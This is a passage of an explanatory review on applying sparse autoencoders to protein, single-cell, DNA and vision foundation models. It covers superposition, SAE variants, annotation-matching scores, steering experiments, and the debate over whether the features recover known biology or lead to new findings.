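# Sparse autoencoders for discovery in protein, biological and vision foundation models

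## How sparse autoencoders are applied to scientific models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger network into many separate components, called features. Ideally each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise, such as a metal-binding site in a protein or the dorsal fin of a fish. The method became widely known in 2023 through work on language models. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

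Since 2024, researchers have applied SAEs to networks trained on proteins, DNA, single cells and images. These networks predict well and have processed more data than any laboratory could annotate or inspect by hand, so they may have picked up regularities that nobody has yet described. An SAE is one way to look for them.

### What the models take in and predict

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad, unlabelled data and then reused for many tasks. The data need no labels because the network usually learns by predicting a hidden part of each input, and that hidden part serves as the correct answer.

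A protein language model takes a protein's sequence, written in an alphabet of twenty amino acids, and predicts the amino acids that the developers have masked. Much of the SAE work on proteins uses ESM-2. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, trained a more recent relative, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion sequences. Evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so a network that predicts missing amino acids well has probably learned statistics related to folding and function. Researchers disagree about how far this amounts to knowledge of folding. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), an early application of SAEs to ESM-2, cites evidence that such networks mainly store coevolutionary patterns (amino acids at different positions that change together over evolutionary time) rather than the physics of folding.

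Structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold and Boltz also start from a sequence, but they predict a three-dimensional shape and learn from experimentally determined structures. Evo 2, a DNA model, takes in a stretch of genome and predicts the next letter. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies SAEs to two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT. These models take in the activity of many genes in one cell, measured from its RNA, and predict genes or activity levels that have been hidden from them. Vision models such as DINOv3 cut a picture into small patches and learn from unlabelled photographs, largely by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

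### Activations and superposition

Each layer of these networks computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every input position, such as an amino acid, a gene or an image patch. The smallest ESM-2 has six layers and 320 numbers per amino acid, so a protein of 200 amino acids yields 200 vectors of 320 numbers at each layer. Researchers usually call each of the 320 slots a neuron, and they can record the values of all of them. For example, Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the model card for the largest ESMC, describes a single setting that makes the network return the activations of all its layers.

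Such a network can seldom be interpreted by listing the inputs on which a single neuron's value is high. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this response to unrelated inputs polysemanticity and give superposition as one hypothesised cause.

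In superposition, a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each concept was rare, it stored more than two in overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them.

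*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a simple case that shows why rarity matters. Two concepts, f₁ and f₂, each present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first is present, and a negative h means the second is. This reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each concept occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance can be recovered. At p = 0.01, that is about 99%. Recovery this high requires a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative values separately, because a linear readout of h recovers at most half the variance, however rare the concepts are.

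Many biological concepts are rare. For example, most proteins have no zinc finger, and most cells are not neurons. Still, hard-to-read neurons in a model do not prove superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, two concepts can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the model's neurons, so that every neuron responds to both. With or without superposition, a useful method has to look for directions rather than individual neurons. If there is superposition, it also has to be able to return more directions than the layer has dimensions.

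### The autoencoder step by step

An SAE takes one activation x, a vector of d numbers, and turns it into a much longer list z of n feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds x from that list. In the form that Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use for images, the encoder is

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

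and the decoder is

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder subtracts an offset b_dec, multiplies by a matrix W_enc with one row per feature, adds a bias b_enc for each feature, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder is linear. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to lower the loss

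L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The loss uses no labels. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, and the constant λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that sum. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Developers usually also fix each dictionary entry at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the entries.

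As a small example, let the activation be x = (3, 4, −2) and the dictionary have six entries. For simplicity, b_dec is zero and each row of the encoder equals the corresponding dictionary entry, so each entry's score is its dot product with x.

| Entry | Direction | Score | Bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.4 | −1.5 | 0 |
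| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two entries remain, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, −1) = (3, 4, −2), the original activation. Entry 3 overlaps with entry 1, so interference gives it a score of 1.4, which its negative bias removes. The first of the three numbers is hard to interpret by itself because a value of 3 could come from entry 1 or entry 2. The encoder would miss entries 5 and 6 if both were present at strength 2, because they would cancel.

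The penalty also makes training settle on strengths that are slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, all from the penalty. Lowering the two strengths to 4.95 and 1.95 adds 0.005 of error but reduces the penalty to 0.69, for a total loss of 0.695.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this shrinkage with the TopK variant, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It keeps the k largest strengths for each input, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. In the example above, k = 2 would keep the scores 5 and 2 and discard the 1.4 without needing a bias. The developer chooses the number of active features directly by setting k. For example, the SAE behind Biohub's public atlas of proteins allows 64 active features out of 16,384 at each amino acid, according to Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*.

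A fixed k gives every input the same number of active features, however much the input contains. BatchTopK, proposed in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), pools a batch of inputs and keeps the largest strengths across the pool, so only the average number per input is fixed. On a language model, the number of active features ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. After training, a constant threshold replaces the pooled selection, so an input's features no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

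Matryoshka sparse autoencoders address a problem that arises with larger dictionaries. According to Biohub, a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. This splitting can destroy the general feature or leave gaps in what it detects. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a gap, known as absorption, in which a language-model feature for female words stopped responding to the name "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a feature for "Lily" alone. The Matryoshka method trains nested dictionaries together. The first few entries must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must each larger set that includes them, up to the full dictionary, so the early entries have to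 stay general. In one test on a language model, this cut a standard measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Absorption matters in biology because a feature with a gap can look like one that has missed some members of a protein family.

Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead entries, which no input activates. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries were dead without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead entries on the remaining reconstruction error. They also warn against treating good reconstruction as the goal, because an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure worth studying.

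### From activations to a labelled feature

Most of the work in applying an SAE is finding out what its numbered directions represent, but the first step, before training, is to choose a layer of the model. Biohub aimed for a layer about three quarters of the way through ESMC, where its analyses had found the representations most useful across a range of tasks. Simon and Zou trained SAEs on all six layers of the small ESM-2. Structure-prediction models need an extra step because they hold a vector for every pair of positions as well as for every position, and a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 pairs. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) first compress the table of pairs into a short summary for each position, then train one SAE on both kinds of information.

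To train an SAE, researchers run many inputs through the frozen model and fit the SAE to the activations. Simon and Zou used five million protein sequences and dictionaries of 10,240 entries, 32 times the width of the layer. Beattie and colleagues used 100 million image patches and 16,384 entries. Researchers usually train several SAEs with different settings and keep one, and they can use labels to choose it. Simon and Zou kept the SAE whose best features matched known protein annotations most closely. Although the training itself uses no labels, choosing an SAE this way favours dictionaries that reproduce what the annotation database already contains.

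The researcher then collects the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and looks for what they share. A biologist with a particular question can shorten the search by ranking features by how well each separates two groups, such as two subspecies of butterfly.

Proteins allow a more systematic comparison because curated databases such as Swiss-Prot mark binding sites, domains and other properties amino acid by amino acid. The researcher picks a threshold above which a feature counts as "on", then computes precision and recall. Precision is the share of "on" positions that carry the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated positions where the feature is on. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72.

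F1 scores depend heavily on how one counts recall, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the counting rule. One of Simon and Zou's features was active on just two positions in each member of a family of domains hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall was 0.011 when they counted amino acids and 1.0 when they counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. They use the count by domain. Migliorini and colleagues report both kinds of count for Boltz-2. At one late layer, 24.0% of annotations had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 when counted by single positions, and 49.6% did when counted by whole molecular complexes. Some matches may also arise by chance, because each annotation is matched to the best of thousands of features at several thresholds. The usual safeguard is to choose the feature on one set of proteins and score it on another.

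Many features match no annotation, so researchers use a language model to describe them. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins with weak, strong and zero activation of a feature and had it write a description. They then gave it the description and details of new proteins, and asked it to predict how strongly the feature would activate on each. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such a score mixes up how coherent the feature is with how well the language model writes. It instead tests only whether a handful of activating examples share a recognisable pattern, without using a description. Used as a filter, this test cut the number of features that had to be evaluated for each interpretable one found by a factor of about 4.4, but it recovered only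 a little over half of the interpretable features.

The last step is steering. The researcher runs an input through the model, replaces the activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and sets one feature to a new strength. The researcher then adds back the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct and lets the model finish. If strengthening a supposed "glycine" feature makes the model predict more glycine, the feature has a causal role in the computation, which a database match cannot establish. Shi and colleagues therefore place intervention well above readability on their six-level scale of claims about features. However, steering is an experiment on the model and does not show whether the organism works the same way.

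### Probes and older unsupervised methods

A supervised probe starts from a label. To find out whether DINOv3 represents eyes, a researcher gathers patches with and without eyes and trains a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to tell them apart from the activations alone. High accuracy on new patches shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, since many properties can be read this way even from networks with random weights. Low accuracy does not prove that the concept is absent, because linear classifiers can miss concepts in superposition. The main limitation for discovery is that a researcher has to think of the label first.

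Clustering needs no labels. The usual version, k-means, sorts activations into k groups so that each activation is closest to the average of its own group. It can be viewed as an extreme SAE in which each input activates only one entry, always at the same strength. A patch of striped wing goes into one cluster, which may represent stripes, wings or striped wings, but the method cannot record "striped" and "wing" as separate properties of the patch.

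Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It can't return more directions than each activation has dimensions, so it finds at most 320 per layer in the small ESM-2. If a layer stores more concepts than that, some must share a component. Each component also has a nonzero value, positive or negative, on nearly every input, which makes it hard to name.

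Non-negative factorisation rebuilds each activation as a sum of parts with non-negative weights, so parts can be added but not subtracted. Activations contain negative numbers, so Beattie and colleagues use a relaxed form, SemiNMF, which keeps the weights non-negative but lets the parts contain negative numbers. Of the older methods, it is the most similar to an SAE. However, it does not explicitly encourage only a few parts to be active, and it finds the weights by repeated updates, whereas an SAE uses a trained encoder.

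### Four grades of result

Findings from sparse autoencoder features vary widely in how much they add to existing science. The lowest grade is recovery, in which a feature matches a concept scientists had already labelled, such as a feature active on zinc fingers and little else. In an extension, a feature assigns a known concept to an item whose database entry lacks it, such as a zinc finger in a protein that no curator has marked. A new pattern is a coherent feature that matches no existing annotation and that no other evidence has yet confirmed. A confirmed finding is a previously unknown claim that a feature suggested and that independent data or an experiment then confirmed.

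Findings of every grade should be compared with what a supervised analysis could have found. A supervised analysis could nearly always have made a recovery, because the label exists and anyone could train a probe on it. Recoveries are useful mainly as a check on the method. Beattie and colleagues use them this way because a truly new finding has no known answer to check against. Supervised methods can often make extensions too, since a classifier trained on the labelled zinc fingers can be run on the unlabelled proteins. The SAE may still save work, because a single dictionary covers hundreds of labels at once.

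It is harder to tell whether simpler methods would have found a pattern when the pattern is new. Researchers can't train a probe for a sequence motif or wing marking that nobody has identified yet. But they often have other labels, such as which patients were ill or which subspecies each butterfly belongs to, and a classifier trained on those labels might lead them to the same pattern, as might clustering. A confirmed finding is a scientific result whichever method could have produced it, but it is evidence for SAEs in particular only to the extent that simpler methods would have missed it.

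Researchers interpret the results so far in three ways. Some think features recover established knowledge in far more detail than single neurons do, which would make SAEs a sound tool for interpreting scientific models. Some think unlabelled features already lead to new findings, or soon will. Others think features mostly reflect correlations in the training data, such as genes that tend to be active together or proteins that share an ancestor, rather than the mechanisms scientists are looking for. Those who hold this third view often also doubt that features are real units of the model at all. Many researchers hold more than one of these views. Simon and Zou argue that features recover established knowledge, and also propose possible new protein motifs. Kendiukhov finds organised biological knowledge in single-cell models but very little of the logic by which genes regulate one another.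 Beattie and colleagues hope for discovery, but present their own results as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

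## The view that features recover known biology: protein language models

ESM-2 learned from protein sequences alone, without structures or a list of binding sites. Yet many of its features correspond to entries in catalogues that biologists compiled by hand over decades. The view that features recover established knowledge starts from this fact.

The catalogues were slow to build because, to identify a motif (a short sequence pattern that recurs in proteins with a shared function), experimenters must first locate the regions that share the function and then align them. By 2025 the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 motifs, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. An SAE recovers many known sites and domains in one training run, and the resulting list is useful even if it contains nothing new. In *Decoding Loss-of-Function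 Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, researchers matched features to annotations such as kinase domains and ATP-binding sites, then examined mutations that swap one amino acid for another. The more positions at which a mutation pushed a matched feature below its normal strength, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory assays, although the method had not learned from any assay data. The familiar label is useful here because it names the site that the mutation probably damaged.

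Other uses are closer to auditing. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies an SAE to a model that predicts how well nanobodies (small antibody fragments) withstand heat. The features pointed to amino acids that specialists already knew to be stabilising, which gives some reassurance about the model's predictions, though specialists had to interpret the features by hand.

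### Features against neurons

The most cited evidence comes from Simon and Zou, who trained SAEs on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has eight million parameters. They have since released SAEs for a version with 650 million. They took 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and converted their annotations into yes-or-no labels for each residue (amino acid) in the chain. They dropped labels too rare to score, which left 433 concepts, including disulfide bonds, signal peptides and specific types of domain.

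They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, tried five activation thresholds for each feature-concept pair, and kept the threshold with the highest F1 score. A pair counted as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in both halves of the protein set. They applied the same procedure to the 320 neurons in each layer.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, the version later published in *Nature Methods* has 2,309 features instead of 2,548, and the other figures are unchanged.

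Comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference, because a layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. The preprint's figures amount to 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The 25% may be too high, because the methods section describes a count of feature–concept pairs, which would count a feature twice if it matched two concepts, and Simon and Zou elsewhere put the share of labelled features below 20%. The number of concepts covered is the better comparison. The features cover a third of the 433 concepts, and the neurons cover about 3%.

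A larger dictionary is also more likely to match a concept by chance. To control for this, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroyed what the network had learned, and trained new SAEs of the same size on the scrambled network's activations. These SAEs produced hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The matches to 143 concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, not on dictionary size or the proteins' amino-acid make-up alone.

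Many features match the same concept, often because each is narrower than the label. In one group of kinase features, one is active on the helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and others at different places near the loop. Swiss-Prot labels the whole region as a kinase domain. Features can also be broader than a label. Three features match the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One is almost perfectly specific, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two are also active on barrels in other proteins and score 0.793 and 0.611.

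### What the score rewards

All these figures depend on Simon and Zou's choice to count recall by domain, while they count precision by residue.

Suppose a database marks 20 copies of a domain, each 30 residues long, so that 600 residues carry the label. A feature is active on 40 residues, and 36 of them lie inside 18 of the domains. Precision is 36/40 = 0.90. Recall by domain is 18/20 = 0.90, so the domain-level F1 is 0.90. Recall by residue is 36/600 = 0.06, so the residue-level F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.06 / (0.90 + 0.06), or about 0.11. The feature therefore looks like an excellent detector of the domain if recall is counted by domain, but nearly useless if it is counted by residue. The table compares it with two other hypothetical features.

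| Feature | Active residues | Of these, inside a domain | Domains found | Domain-level F1 | Residue-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks two residues per domain | 40 | 36 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Marks whole domains | 600 | 540 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Active inside and outside equally | 400 | 200 | 20 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Counting by residue favors features that cover the full extent of an annotation. A feature that picks out only the two catalytic residues of a long domain would fail, though it may be the most informative feature of all. Counting by domain favors features that mark something in every copy, and it doesn't distinguish the first two rows. It also lets the third feature pass the 0.5 threshold, although half of that feature's activity lies outside the domain. A feature that finds every domain would pass with a precision of just over one third.

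The domain rule is especially lenient when a domain fills most of a protein. If a domain covers 80% of every protein in a family, a feature that is active at five random positions in each member and nowhere else has a precision of about 0.8, finds practically every domain, and has an F1 of about 0.89. This feature distinguishes only the family and carries no information about where the domain begins or ends. Random positions in the right protein would mostly miss short annotations such as active sites, so a match to a short site is better evidence that a feature tracks the site itself.

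Features specific to a protein family or domain are common. *RumiFold* (2026), a project that teaches a language model to fold proteins, reports that most of its labelled features detect a family or domain and are active on a few residues of each member. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, find that ESM-2 represents a protein through a mixture of general and family-specific features.

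### Whole proteins and larger models

Many biological labels apply to a whole protein. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary whose terms range from general to specific, describes what a protein does, which process it takes part in and where in the cell it works, usually without naming the residues responsible. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on two kinds of ESM-2 vector, one for each residue and one for each protein (*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, 2025). Many of the protein-level features were closely associated with Gene Ontology terms, both general and specific.

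They also trained transcoders, which use one layer's activation to predict what a later stage of the network computes from it, again through a few active features. A transcoder's features therefore describe a step in the computation as well as a state. Both SAE and transcoder features were easier to interpret than ESM-2's neurons.

The team labelled the features by having Claude compare each one's activity with what was known about the proteins. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features most often corresponded to protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic and biosynthetic processes. Family and function are hard to separate when a single vector represents the whole protein. Members of a family usually share a function, so a feature that is active for the family will also match the function's label. Residue-level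 features make it possible to check which residues a feature depends on, which a whole-protein vector cannot show.

Fraser, a scientist outside the team, says in The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* that the study was among the first of several similar papers that appeared at about the same time. Several groups independently found readable features, which supports the recovery view. But Fraser doubts how practical the approach is, saying, "We've got AI interpreting AI."

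Simon and Zou's results raised the question of scale. A review of their preprint on PREreview asked why they had used only the smallest ESM-2, and cited evidence that the family improves on practical tasks up to 150 million parameters and then gets worse. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, went to three billion parameters, the version that supplies the structure predictor ESMFold with its representations. They used Simon and Zou's scoring with 476 concepts, and dictionaries of 20,480 features for both the large model and the small one. These are the numbers of concepts for which their TopK SAEs had a feature with an F1 above 0.5, for the main types of annotation:

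| Type of annotation | Concepts tested | Found in the 3-billion model | Found in the 8-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 195 (76%) | 72 (28%) |
| Regions | 55 | 20 (36%) | 13 (24%) |
| Motifs | 37 | 5 (14%) | 3 (8%) |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 5 (100%) | 4 (80%) |
| All types, including others | 476 | 233 (49%) | 95 (20%) |

The large model is clearly ahead, but 123 of its 138 additional concepts are domains. Because domains are long, the scoring rule is most lenient on them, and recognising a protein family helps most with them. The gain in short motifs is two concepts out of 37. A larger model may simply recognise many more protein families.

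Part of the gap may also come from the SAEs, since the number of recovered concepts depends on both the model and the SAE. In the same small model, Simon and Zou found up to 143 of 433 concepts, while Parsan and colleagues found 95 of 476. Simon and Zou had trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one that matched Swiss-Prot best. Parsan and colleagues allowed 100 active features at each residue in both models, which is a lot for the small model's 320-dimensional activations but much less for the larger model's 2,560-dimensional ones.

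The SAE's design mattered little in the large model. Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries should suit the organisation of proteins from folds down to single residues, also found 233 concepts there. In the small model they found 72, fewer than the TopK SAEs.

Parsan and colleagues also measured how much of the information ESMFold needs is kept in the features. They removed every ESM-2 layer from ESMFold's input except the last, then replaced that layer with the SAE's reconstruction. Over 17 test proteins, the predicted structures differed from the experimental ones by 3.2 ångströms on average (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.9 with the original layer and 15.1 with no ESM-2 input. The features therefore retain most of what ESMFold needs to predict these structures, but ESMFold already predicted all 17 proteins reasonably well, so the test does not cover hard cases.

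### Putting the annotations into training

Researchers label the features of an ordinary SAE after training, and some of those features inevitably mix several concepts. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) supply the labels during training instead. They reserve one feature for each chosen concept and leave the rest unassigned.

For the reserved features, a linear classifier first learns to predict the concepts from the activation x, using annotated proteins. Each reserved feature then takes its encoder direction from the classifier:

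W_def = W_pred · exp(r)

Here W_pred holds one row of classifier weights per concept, and r holds one adjustable number per concept, so exp(r) changes each row's length but not its direction. The annotations determine what a reserved feature responds to. The reconstruction loss can change r but not W_pred, so it affects only how strongly the feature responds.

Without intervention, the decoder tended to reconstruct the activation from the free features instead of the reserved ones. Liu and colleagues therefore raise a concept's reserved feature to at least the average strength of the free features whenever the classifier gives that concept a probability above 0.5. They also add a loss term that encodes rules of the Gene Ontology, such as the rule that every protein with a specific function also has the more general function above it.

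They tested the method on the largest ESM-2, with 15 billion parameters, by predicting Gene Ontology terms. The table gives averages over the ontology's three branches, and higher is better for every metric. F_max is the highest F-score across all decision thresholds, AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, and AUC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate.

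| Method | Labels used to learn the directions? | F_max | AUPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | No | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on ESM-2 activations | Yes | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | Yes | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE easily beats the ordinary SAE. Compared with the linear probe, which had the same kind of supervision, it does better on two measures and worse on one. Unlike the probe, it can also be used to steer ESM-2. Liu and colleagues hid half the residues in proteins with a given function and had ESM-2 fill them in. When they strengthened the matching feature, the predicted structures moved closer to those of natural proteins with that function.

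Reserving features makes the method less useful for discovery, because a reserved feature can stand only for a concept that somebody supplied. Its match with that concept is no longer evidence that the network's own representations were organised around it. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction loss adjust the classifier's directions too, reconstruction improved slightly but the AUC fell sharply. The directions that best reconstruct ESM-2's activations are apparently different from those that best predict Gene Ontology terms, so we should not expect an ordinary SAE to reproduce the ontology neatly.

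The free features could still represent something new, and they might be easier to search once the reserved features have captured the familiar concepts. This is conjecture, because Liu and colleagues' experiments all concern named concepts.

### Unmatched features and the meaning of a match

More than 80% of Simon and Zou's features match no Swiss-Prot concept. *RumiFold* uses a far longer list, with 562 residue-level concepts and 8,714 protein-level ones, but still labels only 21.3% of the 16,384 features from an SAE on ESMC's activations. The figure for an untrained dictionary on the project's own model is 1.1%. The evidence is strong that some features match known biology, but these counts do not support the claim that known biology accounts for most features.

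They do not refute it either, because a feature may represent known biology and still have no matching annotation. Simon and Zou's comparison left out several kinds of Swiss-Prot annotation, including membrane-spanning regions, DNA-binding regions and sequence repeats, so a feature that detected any of these perfectly could go unlabelled. Another of their features responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a fold that is well known to structural biologists but has no Swiss-Prot annotation. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explores this possibility by comparing features of the same small ESM-2 with the protein's local three-dimensional shape. Databases also have gaps, so a correct feature can be scored as wrong where an annotation is missing.

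The feature descriptions that Claude wrote for Simon and Zou support the same conclusion. Across 1,200 features, including both matched and unmatched ones, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation strength was 0.72. How well a feature could be described barely correlated with how well it matched Swiss-Prot (0.11). However, the test was fairly easy, because Claude could see each protein's name and family and had to predict only the feature's peak activation in that protein. A good score shows that Claude could tell which proteins activate a feature, but it doesn't show which residues activate it or why.

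The matches also need careful interpretation, because an F1 score measures overlap, and a feature can overlap with an annotation without representing what the annotation means. For example, disulfide bonds join pairs of cysteines, so a feature for cysteine in general will be active at every disulfide bond. Simon and Zou's shuffled network is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, since its single-amino-acid features matched no concept. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies a separate check for amino-acid identity to features from ESMFold's folding module.

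A feature may match a known motif only because it tracks a common sequence pattern, and this is hard to rule out. Biologists recognise motifs by their conserved sequence patterns, and training a network to predict hidden amino acids rewards it for learning the same patterns. A feature active on the cysteines that hold a zinc ion would score equally well whether the network represents zinc binding or only the usual spacing of cysteines in a large group of proteins. Like a successful probe, the match shows that ESM-2 encodes the concept but not that the model uses it.

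Steering can test whether a model uses a feature, and Simon and Zou tried it on a simple, measurable pattern, the glycine at every third position in collagen-like proteins. Three features track this repeat. Simon and Zou took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three places later, and strengthened the three features only at the glycine. This raised the model's probability of glycine at the hidden position as well. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened. So the repeat features influence predictions as their label suggests, at least in the few short sequences tested.

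Parsan and colleagues steered a feature for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, while predicting the structure of the muscle protein myoglobin. Turning the feature down made ESMFold predict a structure with 31.5% more surface exposed to water, and the shift persisted when ESMFold received the unaltered sequence. They acknowledge that a smaller model or a supervised probe might have had the same effect. Both experiments concern simple properties, and nobody has run a comparable test on most of the thousands of matched features.

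A feature that matches a Swiss-Prot or Gene Ontology label recovers something already known, and in Liu and colleagues' comparison the linear probe predicted known functions considerably better than the ordinary SAE did. The SAE's advantage is breadth, since it also covers concepts nobody thought to test and proteins no curator has examined. Biohub has published SAE activations for all 6.8 billion proteins in its ESM Atlas, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). When a well-matched feature is active on a protein without the label, the database may be missing that label. Simon and Zou found this for a protein whose Nudix box, a short metal-binding motif, was not marked in Swiss-Prot.

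## The view that unlabelled features lead to new findings

Researchers who hope to make discoveries with SAEs are most interested in features that match no annotation. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the general case for using SAEs for discovery. They write mainly about language models but cite work on proteins and DNA as promising examples of the same approach.

### Known and unknown concepts

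Peng and colleagues begin with results that had made many researchers pessimistic about SAEs. One evaluation used 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. Another evaluation compared ways to make a model write about a chosen concept, and prompting or fine-tuning the model worked better than strengthening an SAE feature. The classifier result is easy to explain, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation, so a classifier trained only on the features has less information to use.

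In both evaluations, the researchers named the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines to learn what makes people engage with them. They selected the features that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe each one. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic modelling or prompting a language model did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

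Only one premise of this argument, that a probe needs a label chosen in advance, is true by definition. The others are empirical. The dictionary has to contain the concept that answers the question and be small enough to search. Its features have to be precise, and somebody has to describe the relevant feature correctly and check the description against data. Peng and colleagues illustrate the need for precision with a language model that wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. A feature for animals in general would have been much weaker evidence.

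A scientific discovery also requires the model to have learned something that scientists do not know. The argument does not establish this, because Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, even if it is familiar. An SAE can therefore meet their standard while recovering only known concepts.

Supporters of this view have a good answer to the worry that features are unreliable. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label every headline for protests and test the claim directly. This test doesn't use the SAE, so a misleading feature wastes some time but doesn't corrupt the result. In detection and steering, however, an unreliable feature directly makes the result worse.

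Findings suggested by unlabelled features are harder to check in biology than in text. A language model can label thousands of headlines in minutes, but testing whether an uncharacterised protein binds zinc usually takes laboratory work. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on quicker checks, such as other databases and predicted structures, which vary in how independent they are of the model under study.

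### Missing annotations in protein databases

Many of the candidate discoveries concern proteins, though one is a claimed biomarker for Alzheimer's disease. The most modest ones fill gaps in databases. For example, Simon and Zou found a Nudix box that was missing from Swiss-Prot. Their claim extends a known motif to one more protein. Biochemists already have a 23-residue consensus pattern for this motif, so a simple pattern search might have found the same protein.

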